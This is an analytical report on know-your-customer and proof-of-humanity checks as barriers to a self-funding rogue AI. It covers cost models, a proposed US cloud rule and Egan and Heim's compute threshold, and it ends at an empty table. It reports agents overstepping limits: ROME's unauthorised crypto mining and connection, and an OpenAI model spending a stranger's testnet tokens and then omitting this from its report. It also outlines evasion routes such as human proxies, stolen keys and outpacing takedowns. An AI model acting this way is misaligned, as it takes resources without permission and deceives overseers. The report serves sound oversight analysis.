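# Identity checks on cloud, finance and online work platforms as a barrier to rogue AI

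## What a rogue AI would have to buy, and how identity checks work

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks are procedures a company uses to establish who a customer is, before or while serving them. Banks carry them out because laws against money laundering require it, and crypto exchanges, payment apps and some freelance marketplaces run similar checks. Governments have also considered requiring them of cloud providers, particularly those selling infrastructure as a service (IaaS), which is the rental of servers, storage and networks over the internet. In a newer and looser kind of check, called proof of humanity, the company wants evidence that an account belongs to a human being but may not need to know which one.

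Both kinds of check have come up in discussions of rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside the control of the people responsible for it. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio points out in *How Rogue AIs may Arise* that developers could build a potentially rogue system unwittingly, because a system's behaviour may not match what they intended and because competition favours more powerful and more autonomous systems. A rogue AI would need compute, the computing power (mostly specialised chips) on which companies train and run AI models, and it would also need money unless it stole everything it used. The companies that rent out compute and move money could ask customers to identify themselves. How far this would limit what a rogue AI could accumulate is an open question, as is how much privacy and money ordinary customers would lose and how many would be excluded.

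Most evidence on how well identity checks work comes from people trying to evade them, such as fraudsters and people dodging sanctions. An AI would be hindered by having no face, passport or legal name of its own, but it could fill in any number of forms at any hour.

### The resource loop

A program stops running if nobody pays its hosting bill. To keep running without a sponsor, a rogue AI would have to earn or take money, keep it somewhere it can be spent, buy compute or access to a model, and use these to get more money. Each step normally goes through a business where customers have accounts, first a work platform or a shop, then a bank or payment service, and then a cloud provider or a model company.

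*Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes this loop in detail. The title is the paper's term for a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and spending resources, without continuing human involvement. The paper sets out four levels leading to such a system. At the first, an agent (an AI model connected to tools that let it browse, run code and call other services) uses accounts, compute and payment methods supplied by a human sponsor, who can end it by revoking its credentials. At the second, the agent controls its own funds and covers its own costs. At the third, it can also start copies of itself on new machines and pass on its keys, memory and policies, so losing any one machine matters little. At the fourth, it can rewrite its strategies and code when a platform changes its rules or it loses a source of income.

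Self-funding begins at a break-even condition. Over some period, say a day, the agent's expected revenue has to be at least as large as its operating cost:

expected revenue ≥ inference + tools + cloud + transaction fees + retries

Inference means running the model. Tools are the outside services the agent calls, cloud covers rented servers and storage, and retries are the money the agent spends on failed attempts.

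Covering its costs does not yet make an agent hard to stop. Qu and colleagues observe that a self-funding agent still depends on a particular host or on an account behind an identity gate, and whoever shuts that off disables the agent regardless of its balance. To get free of that dependence, the agent has to win a race:

rate of new copies > rate of takedowns

To persist, a line of rogue AI agents must produce new working copies faster than providers, platforms and police remove old ones, but each copy can be short-lived.

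The two inequalities are more an accounting tool than a prediction, and whether they hold depends on the numbers put into them. Qu and colleagues acknowledge that no fully self-sovereign agent existed when they wrote, in April 2026, and they give unreliable performance over long tasks as a main reason. One of their examples of income is a developer's report on LinkedIn that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or roughly $29 a day. This is one person's own account of a single week, so it is weaker evidence than the measurements of AI on freelance work discussed later in connection with work platforms.

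An AI agent would struggle to open a bank account because it has no identity as a natural person. Qu and colleagues therefore assume that it would use a crypto wallet, where whoever has the key has the funds. They also expect that the first such agents would have people behind them. A developer could let each copy keep all it earns, but would more likely share a wallet with the copies or collect a kind of tax on their surplus. Investigators can look for the person who collects the proceeds, but that person can also help the agent get past identity checks by acting as a human proxy, a person who lends, sells or uses their own identity on behalf of someone or something else. The agent is arguably not rogue as long as the developer can stop it by draining the wallet. It becomes rogue when the developer loses that control or abandons the agent.

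### Own weights or someone else's model

What a rogue AI has to buy depends on where its model runs. A trained model consists of its weights, the long list of numbers that training produced. The AI may have a copy of its own weights, either because the developer published them or because somebody (conceivably the AI itself) copied them from the developer's computers. It can then run on any machine that is large enough. For a capable model, that means a machine with graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI work.

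This example assumes that one data-centre GPU rents for $2.50 an hour, a round figure; real prices vary with the chip, the seller and the length of the contract. A server with eight GPUs, a common unit of rental, costs 8 × 24 × $2.50 = $480 a day, or $14,400 for a 30-day month. The blog-writing agent would have covered about 6 percent of that. The largest models do not fit on one such server, and a system that needed ten would pay $4,800 a day for servers alone.

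An agent that calls somebody else's model over the internet needs none of this hardware. The part that persists is a fairly small program with its memory, instructions and keys, which a cheap ordinary server can hold. The heavy computation runs on the model company's machines, and the agent pays according to use. MiniMax, a developer cited by Qu and colleagues, reports that its M2.5 model costs about one dollar an hour to run under certain configurations. That makes $24 a day, slightly less than the blog income. Little should be read into how close the two figures are, because the cost is a company's claim about its own product and the income comes from a different set-up. But the comparison does show that the break-even points for the two kinds of rogue system differ by a factor of about twenty.

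Buying access from a model company is cheaper than renting GPUs, but it exposes a rogue AI to more monitoring. The model company processes every request, so it can scan the content for abuse, slow the account down or cut it off. A company that rents out GPUs knows much less about what happens on its machines and has to rely on payments, network traffic and how quickly the customer adds servers. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, though, any hosting company can sell access to that model, and the developer no longer controls who the customers are.

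Neither seller's identity check helps much when an intruder comes in through an existing customer's account. *RobertM's Shortform* describes such a case at the online forum LessWrong. An attacker used an old key to the forum's account at Amazon's cloud service to generate millions of tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) from several of Anthropic's Claude models. Because the account belonged to a real customer, stricter checks at registration would not have kept the attacker out, though monitoring for unusual use might have stopped the attacker sooner. The case doesn't show whether an AI could find such a key, but an AI that did could use it in the same way.

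### The steps of a know-your-customer check

A full identity check, like the one a bank runs on a new business customer, has about seven steps. Online services often use only a few of them and may require only an email address, a phone number and a payment card.

The company begins by collecting details. A person gives a name, date of birth, address and often a national identity number. A business gives its registered name and number, its directors and the purpose of the account. An AI cannot truthfully supply these details about itself. Qu and colleagues note that legal systems do not recognise software as an independent legal actor, so an AI has to apply in the name of a person or company that has either agreed to this or does not know about it.

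The applicant then uploads a picture of a passport or identity card for the company to verify. Software or a trained examiner looks for signs of alteration, compares the printed data with the machine-readable lines and, where possible, checks a government or credit register. These checks can show that the document is genuine, but not that it belongs to the person who sent it.

Companies use a liveness check to test whether a face shown to a camera belongs to a person who is present. The applicant records a short video, sometimes turning their head on request, while software looks for signs of a printed photograph, a mask, or a replayed or synthetic recording. The software also compares the face with the photograph on the applicant's identity document. Passing the check links a living person to a document at one moment, but it doesn't show who will use the account an hour later, so human proxies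 are a persistent problem for these checks.

When the customer is a company, the identity check has to find the beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls a company or account. Many countries set the ownership threshold at around 25 percent and also count other forms of control. This can be the slowest part of the check when ownership runs through a chain of firms in several countries. If a rogue AI is using the account, there may be no natural person who controls it, only one whose name is on it.

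Once the company has the names, it checks them against lists of sanctioned people and firms, politicians whose accounts need extra care, and sometimes customers it has expelled before. These lists catch known offenders, so a rogue AI using an ordinary citizen's name would not match any of them, except perhaps the company's own record of closed accounts.

The identity check itself ends about here, but the legal duty usually continues. Customer due diligence is the wider duty to identify a customer, judge the risk they pose and keep watching the account. A payment company compares the size, timing and destination of transfers with what the customer said the account was for. A cloud provider can do the same with purchases of machines, and Qu and colleagues suggest that regulators could have companies look out for unusual patterns of automated resource buying. Monitoring has an advantage over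 the earlier steps because it works the same way however the customer got in. It is difficult because many legitimate customers also look automated, since businesses routinely let software start and stop servers all day.

Finally, the company acts on what it has found, which may mean demanding more evidence, freezing funds, reporting a suspicion to the authorities or closing the account. Closure inconveniences a human customer or harms them financially, but if a program runs on the account, closure stops that copy of it.

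At every step, a check that turns away more impostors will generally turn away more honest applicants too. The number of honest applicants refused for each impostor stopped depends heavily on how rare impostors are. In an invented example, a cloud company receives a million applications in a year, 100 of them from rogue systems. Its check stops 75 of those and wrongly refuses 1 percent of everyone else, so the company turns away about 10,000 legitimate customers to keep out 75 rogue ones. If only ten rogue systems had applied, it would have turned away practically the same number of legitimate customers.

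### How proof of humanity differs

Know-your-customer (KYC) checks link an account to a particular person, so that someone is accountable for what happens on it. Anonymous proof of humanity shows only that there is a real person behind the account, and is mainly useful for limiting the number of accounts. If each person can hold only one proof, a thousand accounts require a thousand people. This is the aim of personhood credentials, which are digital credentials that show their holder is a real person without revealing who.

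CAPTCHAs are a much simpler test and have existed for decades. They are puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard for software. Qu and colleagues list them, along with requiring a human to confirm certain steps, among the measures that could separate human from non-human users in sensitive settings. CAPTCHAs rely on a gap between what people and programs can do, and AI progress has been narrowing that gap. A credential issued once, after the issuer meets the person, doesn't rely on that gap, but it shares the liveness check's weakness because the holder can pass it on.

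Suppose a person obtains an account honestly and then hands it to a rogue AI. If the company ran a KYC check, it has a name and address that police can use, which may deter others from making such a deal. If the company accepted an anonymous proof instead, police have no one to question, but the issuer may be able to cancel the proof, and under a one-per-person rule the seller has used up the only one they had. The advantage of anonymous proofs is that the company never accumulates passport scans that thieves could copy.

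A cloud provider selling compute needs to know that someone is responsible for the order and can cancel it, and only some form of identification establishes that. A test of whether the order comes from a human would also reject legitimate customers, such as a hospital whose software orders servers automatically.

### Why the lifetime of an account matters

Discussions of identity checks tend to concentrate on the share of impostors who get through. For a system that has to keep paying its way, the time until somebody closes the account can count for as much. The cost works out as follows:

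identity cost per day = cost of one attempt ÷ (success rate × account lifetime in days)

The identity figures in this example are invented. Suppose each attempt to open an account costs $200, all expenses included, and one attempt in four succeeds. The system then needs four attempts on average to get a working account, at a total cost of $800. If the account lasts 20 days, getting it adds $40 to each day's expenses. If it lasts two days, getting it adds $400 a day. The table compares these amounts with the two running costs given above, $480 a day for the rented server with eight GPUs and $24 a day for model access.

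| Account lifetime | Identity cost per day | Daily total with eight GPUs | Daily total with model access only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | $40 | $520 | $64 |
| 10 days | $80 | $560 | $104 |
| 5 days | $160 | $640 | $184 |
| 2 days | $400 | $880 | $424 |

For the system with its own GPUs, identity is a minor expense if an account lasts 20 days but nearly doubles the total cost if it lasts two. For the agent that only buys model access, identity is already the largest expense at 20 days, and at two days an income of $29 a day would no longer come close to covering the total. To raise the cost of identity tenfold at registration instead, the company would have to raise the cost of an attempt from $200 to $2,000 or cut the success rate from one in four to one in forty.

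The break-even formula of Qu and colleagues has no separate entry for identity. Failed applications could be counted as retries, but the formula would still need the lifetime of the account that finally works. Adding that lifetime connects the condition for breaking even with the condition for copies to replace themselves. For example, a copy that earns $600 a day, pays $480 for its GPUs and saves the remaining $120 can buy a new $800 account every 6.7 days. If accounts last 20 days, each copy can pay for three new ones before its own closes, and the number of copies grows. If they last two days, it can pay for less than a third of one, and the copies eventually die out. At a lifetime of 6.7 days, the copies just replace themselves, and revenue just covers costs, including identity.

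Real accounts would be less uniform. One account can hold many machines, and a customer paying $4,800 a day for 80 GPUs would hardly notice another $40 for identity, so part of the effect that people credit to identity checks comes from caps on how much new customers may rent. Closures also come in clusters. When a provider finds that twenty accounts share a payment source or a pattern of use, it can shut all twenty in an afternoon, so a rogue system that relied on the average account lifetime would underestimate its risk. In the AI's favour, a copy that learns from a refusal can pass the lesson to every other copy, so the success rate may climb over time in a way that it would not for scattered human fraudsters. But income would not keep rising in proportion to the number of copies, because they would compete for the same work.

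A provider that shortens account lifetimes by acting on weaker evidence will also close more accounts of people who did nothing wrong, some of whom use those accounts to run a business.

### The dispute over compute

Nobody has measured these quantities for a rogue AI, and informed people have opposite expectations. In November 2024, METR, a research organisation that tests how much AI systems can do on their own, set out a threat model in which it saw no decisive barrier to rogue agents obtaining revenue and GPUs. In May of that year, *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Segerie, 2024) had argued that people concerned with AI safety gave too little attention to AI systems that copy themselves and adapt outside anyone's control, and had called for a nonproliferation treaty. A critic in the discussion that followed thought the threat overrated. The critic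 accepted that such agents might well make money from crime and that this would be hard to prevent, but thought it would be relatively easy to stop them paying for compute.

The belief that no barrier is decisive rests on how widely compute is spread. Many sellers and private owners in many countries have suitable chips, and the sellers differ greatly in how much they ask of customers. A strict rule in one country may send business to another that chooses not to have one. People will act for strangers if the pay is good enough, so lacking a face or a passport need not stop a rogue AI. Police have also struggled to eliminate criminal and insurgent networks that work in small separate groups, even after years of effort. A rogue AI could spread itself out in a similar way, and none of these methods requires superhuman ability.

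The opposing argument is that having to hide would constantly hamper a rogue agent, and that it would become easier to find as it grew. An agent spending millions of dollars would resemble a large criminal organisation, with suppliers, payment trails and human helpers, any of which could give it away. The leading AI companies also train their models on far more compute than a fugitive could rent, so a rogue system of roughly human ability would fall further behind them each year. The critic also reasoned that a world with the political will to slow AI development in general could cut off the supply to rogue agents.

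Much of the disagreement is about scale. Those who doubted that anyone could shut rogue agents out completely granted, in the same discussion, that governments and companies could keep them away from most of the supply. Qu and colleagues similarly write that control by cloud providers, platforms and governments "affects prevalence, not existence." In the rental example, one server costs $480 a day, an ordinary bill for a small firm that would attract no attention. A thousand servers cost $480,000 a day, or about $175 million a year. Few sellers can fill an order that large, and those that can will usually want to know who the buyer is.

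Whether limiting the prevalence of rogue AI is enough remains in dispute. Qu and colleagues think that even a handful of self-sustaining agents could do disproportionate harm. They point to early malware and to botnets, networks of hijacked computers, which seemed marginal at first but had lasting effects. The critic would expect the handful to remain a nuisance. Evidence about identity checks cannot settle this disagreement, which depends on what a small rogue system can do with the compute it has. The evidence does bear on the narrower claim that paying for compute is easy to stop. That claim holds only if nearly every seller of any size checks its customers and closes bad accounts within days, because a buyer that most companies refuse can still try the rest.

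## AI agents that took money or computing power without permission

A rogue AI that pays for what it needs has to deal with businesses that can ask who it is. It can avoid them for a while by taking what it needs instead. Several AI agents did something similar in 2025 and 2026, though none was operating independently of people. One agent mined cryptocurrency on its developer's chips while still in training, another spent from a stranger's test wallet, and a third ran up a large cloud bill for the person who had set it to work.

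### ROME and the diverted GPUs

A research team affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba built ROME, an AI agent for programming and other work with software tools. The team's technical report, *Let It Flow* (2025), describes the incident. It happened during reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model attempts many tasks and rewards strengthen the behavior that led to success. The attempts were supposed to stay inside a sandbox, a closed-off computing environment.

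Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from servers used to train an AI agent. Some of the traffic looked like attempts to reach internal systems, and some looked like cryptocurrency mining, in which computers earn coins by doing calculations for a crypto network. The researchers took this for an ordinary security problem, such as a badly configured network or an outside intruder, but the violations recurred irregularly over several training runs. The team then compared the firewall's timestamps with its own training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent was calling tools and running code. The logs showed that the agent had started these steps itself, although they were neither requested in its tasks nor needed to complete them.

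ROME took time on GPUs that the team had already set aside for training, which left its own developer with less training capacity and higher running costs. The agent also opened an unauthorised connection to an outside computer, which the researchers considered the most striking part of the episode. They do not say how many GPUs or hours it used or how many coins, if any, it earned, and they name no wallet that would have received the proceeds. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) adds that the team tightened ROME's restrictions and changed its training. It also says that neither the team nor Alibaba immediately responded to requests for comment, so the account relies on what the researchers themselves reported.

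It is unclear why the agent mined. The researchers call the behaviour a side effect of using tools under reinforcement learning. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* warns against interpreting it as a conscious decision, and suggests that the training data may have included material about mining. The article also presents the mining as a way to get a higher reward, but this is hard to reconcile with the researchers' statement that the tasks did not require it. Nothing in the account indicates that ROME was saving money to pay its own costs.

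ROME faced no customer check, and it is hard to see where one could have been applied. A research team affiliated with Alibaba was responsible for the servers, so an identity check would have returned accurate information that raised no concern. The same is true for any system that misbehaves inside the laboratory that trains it.

Mining also shortens the resource loop described earlier, because it turns computing power into money without an employer or a client. Mining on diverted machines can be profitable even when mining on rented ones would lose money, since somebody else pays for the hardware. An AI that supported itself this way might therefore not earn enough to cover the rent if it switched to rented machines.

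### The test wallet

On 26 June 2026, an internal research model at OpenAI spent funds from a crypto wallet without authorisation. OpenAI disclosed the case on 15 October in one of its misalignment reports, which cover model behaviour that goes against instructions or safety rules. *A rogue OpenAI agent robbed a crypto wallet to obtain funds* (Grigera Naón, 2026) reports that the model's task was to revise a crypto trading app and deploy the code on Sepolia, a test version of the Ethereum network. Developers test code there using tokens with little or no real-world value, but the network still charges fees in those tokens.

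OpenAI had not given the model a funded wallet. According to The Block's *OpenAI says research model spent another wallet's testnet ETH without authorization* (2026), the model was free to choose how to complete the task but had no permission to spend from wallets it found. It first tried and failed to get free test tokens from services that give them to developers. It then looked through 362 wallet addresses whose keys were effectively public, found one with enough tokens and used them to pay the fees.

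In its recorded reasoning, the model considered whether it had permission and concluded that the spending was acceptable because the keys were public and the tokens had no cash value. Its final report described the work as done but left out whose tokens the model had spent.

The loss was tiny. The Paypers' *OpenAI model reportedly used testnet crypto wallet without consent* points out that the model moved no tokens to another wallet and only charged network fees to the account. The Free Press Journal's *An OpenAI Agent Stole Funds From A Crypto Wallet* (2026) notes that OpenAI has redacted the exact amount and that nobody has publicly identified the owner. The case is therefore little help in judging whether a model could get hold of real money. People rarely leave valuable funds under keys that anyone can find, and if they do, somebody else will probably empty the wallet first.

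OpenAI was more concerned about the model's reasoning. It concluded that a model can act on its own judgement about likely harm instead of the account holder's permission. The Free Press Journal says the model would have taken real ether if it had been on Ethereum's main network. That is possible, but half of the model's stated justification was that the tokens were worthless, and nobody knows whether it would have gone ahead if they had been worth something.

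OpenAI discovered the spending on 25 September, 91 days later, when it audited earlier runs after expanding its monitoring. It says it has since added protections against live internet access in similar situations, and alerts for security staff if a model goes online without permission. In the previous section's cost example, an account that lasted 91 days would add only about $9 a day to an AI's expenses.

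No customer check protected the wallet, because anyone who holds the key can control a crypto wallet of this kind. A check may have blocked the model earlier, when it tried to get free tokens. The press accounts do not explain why that attempt failed, but services that give tokens away often ration them by account. If a registration requirement stopped the model, the check worked, and the model responded by taking tokens from someone else.

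### The $6,531 cloud bill

The third agent tried to join DN42, a hobbyist network whose members practise the techniques that run the internet's backbone. Lan Tian (2026), in *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42*, reports that the agent posted a request to the network's registry on 9 May 2026. It introduced itself as a friendly AI agent and asked the administrators to register it so that it could connect and index the network for its user. It said it had a deadline the following week, when the key its user had given it for Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, would expire.

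The volunteers told it to read the registration guide. Some worried that an index would mean scanning everybody's machines, and one thought the message did not sound much like an agent and might be a scam. The agent then set up servers at AWS. Its operator shut it down after 24 hours and was left with a bill of $6,531.30. At the example prices used earlier, that would rent a server with eight GPUs for almost two weeks, or pay for about nine months of access to somebody else's model. Lan Tian also writes that members misled the agent for amusement and wasted its AWS traffic, so the agent's mistakes may not account for the whole bill.

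This agent was careless rather than rogue. Its user had given it both the task and the key, and was able to stop it. The agent spent without permission only in the sense that the user had presumably not agreed to a bill of that size.

AWS had no identity-related reason to object, because the account was already open and a person was responsible for it. Any checks AWS made at registration applied to that customer, who also received the bill. It was already clear who owed the money, so a stricter check at registration would only have given AWS more proof of that.

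A spending limit would have been more useful. Goldstuck reports in *AWS re:Invent* that AWS has introduced dollar budgets for individual users and applications, which take effect before a request reaches an AI model. These budgets cover the use of AI models, so they would not necessarily have stopped an agent renting servers, but a similar limit on servers would have. Such limits protect account holders from their own agents, but they would do less against an AI that controlled the account, because it could raise or remove the limit.

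### The difference between taking and buying

In each of these cases, the agent used resources that people had already obtained. Alibaba's researchers had provisioned the GPUs, someone had left tokens in a wallet, and a human customer had an open AWS account. A know-your-customer check happens when someone applies for an account, so an agent that uses what another person has already obtained does not trigger one.

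In a more serious incident in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and datasets, during an internal cybersecurity test. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they also got into the environment of a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and into a user's account at another service that OpenAI did not name. The agents did not buy this access either. The attacker who used an old key to the LessWrong forum's cloud account also got in without buying access, although nobody has suggested that this attacker was an AI.

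Monitoring can catch misuse that a registration check misses. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged the mining regardless of who the customer was. But somebody has to interpret the alert correctly and act on it. ROME's developers at first suspected an ordinary intrusion. At OpenAI, according to Axios, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June about agents moving through the network, but the staff on call decided the test did not need to stop. The breach of Hugging Face followed in July.

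These incidents cannot show how often AI agents take money or computing power without permission. Grigera Naón counted 19 cases on OpenAI's public list of misalignment incidents in October 2026, ranging from reading data without permission to changing business systems. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* quotes the company's caution that such reports describe individual instances and do not reflect how often misalignment occurs. In one of the six, a model used an exposed key to an online service without authorisation. The published record probably also makes identity checks look less effective than they are. When a cloud provider refuses an agent at registration, nobody loses anything and nobody is likely to report it, so people hear about the agents that found another way in.

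Supporters of identity checks can reasonably reply that an agent could not survive for long on resources it took without permission. Owners pay for their chips, so they have a reason to find out where missing capacity went, and once they do, the agent loses all of it at once. The agent can also take only what is within its reach. ROME could mine only while its developers kept the training servers running, and the AWS key was due to expire within days. To stay independent for months, an agent would probably have to buy hosting, chips or model access through its own account, and the seller could then ask who the customer is. Stolen money would not remove this obstacle, because a seller that checks its customers requires proof of identity as well as payment.

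The UK AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, reports that leading models tested in simplified settings did better at obtaining compute and money than at the later steps of self-replication, such as keeping access to that compute.

The reply is more convincing for some systems than for others. Botnets have survived for years on hijacked computers. An agent that calls somebody else's model needs only a small machine, and the theft of one could also go unnoticed for a long time, although the agent would still have to buy or steal access to the model. Theft would be harder to hide for a system running on its own weights, because somebody is likely to miss a server that rents for $480 a day.

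The checks also achieve less when computing power is easy to steal. In the earlier example, an AI that rented eight GPUs paid a total of $520 a day when its accounts lasted 20 days and $880 when they lasted two. Suppose that stealing the same capacity costs $700 a day, including failed attempts and sudden losses (an invented figure, like the identity costs in that example). The AI would rent when accounts last 20 days and steal when they last two. Closing accounts faster would then raise its costs by $180 a day instead of $360, and some of the burden would move from cloud providers to the people whose machines and keys the AI took. If stealing cost only $400 a day, the AI would steal in both cases, and the checks would have no effect on it.

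This substitution is limited in scale. An AI might find one or even ten poorly monitored servers, but it would have far more trouble finding a thousand and keeping them all without an owner noticing.

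## The proposed US rule on identifying cloud customers

A rogue AI that wanted a thousand servers would probably have to rent them, and many of the companies that could supply that many are American. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, pointed out that US cloud providers did not have to verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI chips. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would require providers to verify the identities of foreign customers. As of October 2026 the department appears neither to have finished the rule nor to have formally withdrawn it, so it is not in force. India does have an order of this kind in force.

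The American proposal is still useful to study because the Commerce Department had to work out what a cloud provider should ask customers, how thoroughly it should check the answers and what this would cost. The proposal targets foreign governments and criminal hackers, as do most of the other American measures described below. Nobody designed these measures to stop an AI acting on its own, so how well they would do that depends on details that officials and legislators settled for other reasons.

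### From the 2021 order to the 2024 proposal

President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021, the day before he left office. It addressed hackers abroad who rent servers from American companies, use them to attack American targets and move to new servers before investigators can catch up. The order required the Commerce Department to propose rules under which US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) would verify the identity of foreign customers and keep records about them. It also let the department restrict or ban accounts from a particular country, or held by a particular foreign person, if it found a pattern of malicious use.

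Commerce asked for comments in September 2021 and received 21. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of Commerce responsible for export controls, summarised them in its 2024 proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency*. Providers had no standard list of details to collect from customers, although they normally asked for an email address and a means of payment. Some commenters thought any rule would fail because capable hackers would avoid the checks. Others warned that foreign customers would move to foreign providers.

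In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110, a broad order on AI, gave Commerce two more tasks. It had to make US providers responsible for identity checks by foreign resellers, companies that buy American cloud services and sell them on. It also had to require providers to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks. The proposal of 29 January 2024 covered both orders, and the public could comment on it until 29 April.

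Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025 but left his own 2021 order in force. The 2021 order still calls for checks on foreign customers, but the provisions on resellers and AI training were based on the revoked order. Commerce would presumably have to rewrite much of the proposal before finishing it. The draft rule that the department withdrew in March 2026 was a different one, on exports of AI chips, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

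### What a provider would have to do

Commerce's broad definition of IaaS would cover whole machines, virtual servers that share a machine, free trials, and supporting services such as proxies, as long as the customer could run software of their own choosing. A rogue AI running on its own weights would need this kind of service. The definition would probably exclude access to somebody else's hosted model, because a customer who sends requests to the model cannot install software on it.

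Each provider would write a customer identification program suited to its size and risks. It would first have to separate foreign customers from American ones, since only foreign customers would go through the full check. Citizens, permanent residents, companies organised under US law and anyone in the United States would count as US persons. The provider would have to use "reasonable due diligence" rather than just take a customer's word for this, so Americans would have to hand over some information to show that the rule did not apply to them.

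An AI could not be a customer under the proposed rule, because the Bureau of Industry and Security defined a customer as an individual or entity, and an individual as a natural person. If an AI applied as a person or company, that person or company would legally be the customer, and if they were American, the account would be exempt from the remaining checks even with an AI using it. Checking only foreigners makes some sense when the worry is foreign hackers, but an AI has no nationality, so a rule written for rogue AI would have no reason to treat American names as safer.

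From a foreign customer, and from any foreign beneficial owner of a corporate customer, the provider would collect at least the following:

- full legal or business name
- street address, and the places from which the customer will use the service
- means and source of payment, such as a card number or the address of a crypto wallet
- email address and telephone number
- the internet protocol (IP) addresses from which the customer connects to manage the account, with the date and time of each connection

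Commerce left out national identity numbers, which it thought unnecessary and too burdensome to verify. The provider could confirm the customer's identity using documents, other means or both, provided it formed a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. The proposal did not require a liveness check. Providers could therefore comply with checks of very different strength.

The provider would normally verify a customer before opening the account, but its program could also let the customer use the account during the check, under terms such as restricted permissions or closer monitoring. This matters for a system that has to cover its costs day by day, because an applicant that fails the check after five days has still had five days of service. In the cost example used earlier, that would make failed attempts less wasteful.

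The provider would keep its records for at least two years after the customer closed or last used the account, and would limit access to employees who needed them. Every year it would certify to Commerce that its program was up to date, report how many foreign accounts it had not yet verified, and say when it would close them. It would also report how often it had been unable to verify a customer, though this count would not include impostors who passed the checks.

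A US provider would also have to ensure that each of its foreign resellers had its own identification program, and end the relationship within 30 days if it knew that a reseller had not fixed a problem. Commerce did not extend the rule to the foreign subsidiaries of US providers, and could hardly apply it to companies with no US connection.

Under the provisions on AI training, a provider that knew, or had reason to know, that a foreign customer might use its machines to train a large model with potential uses in cyberattacks would have 15 days to report it. The report would identify the customer and give the expected number of operations, the start and end dates of the training, and the measures protecting the model's weights. The proposal sets no threshold for which models qualify, because Commerce planned to define them in later notices. One passage bears on rogue AI, listing the ability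 to evade human control through deception among the traits that make a model dangerous enough to count as "dual-use." The proposal treats a potentially rogue system as something a foreign customer might train and does not address the possibility that the system could itself be the customer.

Providers could skip the identity checks, but not the training reports, if they convinced Commerce that they had a good program against abuse. They would have to watch for warning signs such as suspicious identity evidence or unusual account activity, and respond by monitoring the account, limiting it to trusted forms of payment or closing it. This exemption might work better against rogue AI than the identity checks, because it relies on monitoring. Its effectiveness would depend heavily on how strictly Commerce judged the programs.

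### Penalties and expected costs

Commerce based the penalties on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the law behind most US sanctions. It expected unintentional violations to lead mainly to civil penalties and deliberate ones to criminal charges. The act allows a civil penalty of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. For a wilful violation, a court can fine the violator up to $1 million and imprison an individual for up to 20 years.

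These penalties would mostly apply to providers that failed to set up a program, certify it or report a training run. Banking history suggests that enforcement would matter as much as the size of the penalties. Egan and Heim write that US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting duties between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reporting rose sharply, and so did customers' efforts to avoid it.

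Commerce estimated the annual cost to industry at between $270,672 and $171.7 million. The range is wide because the department did not know how many companies sell or resell cloud services. At the low end it assumed 25, of which 20 would have new work. At the high end it assumed 1,837, which includes every telecommunications reseller in the country, although it thought most of them would not be affected.

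The estimate for a single customer is more useful. Commerce expected an employee to spend about 20 minutes collecting and verifying the information, at a cost of about $39. It assumed that each company would check between 100 and 1,000 new accounts a year, which looks low for the largest sellers, since the department observed that four providers dominate the market. In its high estimate, revising the written programs would cost slightly more ($72.8 million) than checking the customers ($71.5 million).

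### Egan and Heim's compute threshold

Janet Egan and Lennart Heim had suggested a narrower scheme in 2023. Providers would run thorough checks only on customers using enough compute to train a frontier model, one of the most capable of its time. They proposed setting the threshold at the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, then among the leading models, and adjusting it as training methods and risks changed. They cited an estimate that GPT-4 had cost $50 million to train, and reasoned that companies training models at this scale could afford to comply.

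A provider already records how many hours each customer uses each type of chip for billing. It can convert these hours into a running total of operations without looking at the customer's code or data. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at 50 and 80 percent of the threshold, so that the check can begin early. They would have the provider cut off a customer that reached the threshold without completing the check. They expect few borderline cases, since most customers use far less computing power than a frontier developer.

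The check would go further than the one Commerce proposed. A company would have to show proof of incorporation, name its directors and give its beneficial owners' home addresses, dates of birth and government identity numbers. The provider would ask what the compute was for and could report a customer whose source of money was unclear. An AI developer might try to evade the check by splitting a training project between accounts or providers, as some bank customers split large transactions to stay below the $10,000 level at which banks must report them. Egan and Heim recommend that providers share information to detect this, using techniques that would let them find common customers without exposing their whole customer lists.

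In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagine a rogue AI that behaves like a computer worm and seeks more compute to copy itself. They write that providers should ensure that anyone getting access is a legitimate legal entity. But such a model would seldom use enough compute for their main check to apply.

### A month on eight GPUs

The earlier example of a rented server with eight GPUs shows how large the gap is. Suppose that each GPU can perform 10^15 operations a second and that the software achieves 40 percent of this on average. In 30 days, or 2,592,000 seconds, the server performs:

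8 × 10^15 × 0.4 × 2,592,000 ≈ 8.3 × 10^21 operations

Biden's order provisionally set the threshold for training that providers should report at 10^26 operations, about 12,000 times what the server does in a month. Egan and Heim started from a lower figure, the computation used to train GPT-4. Outside estimates put that at roughly 2 × 10^25 operations, still about 2,400 times the server's monthly total. The table applies the same assumptions to larger systems.

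| Rented system | Rent for 30 days | Operations in 30 days | Time to reach 2 × 10^25 | Time to reach 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
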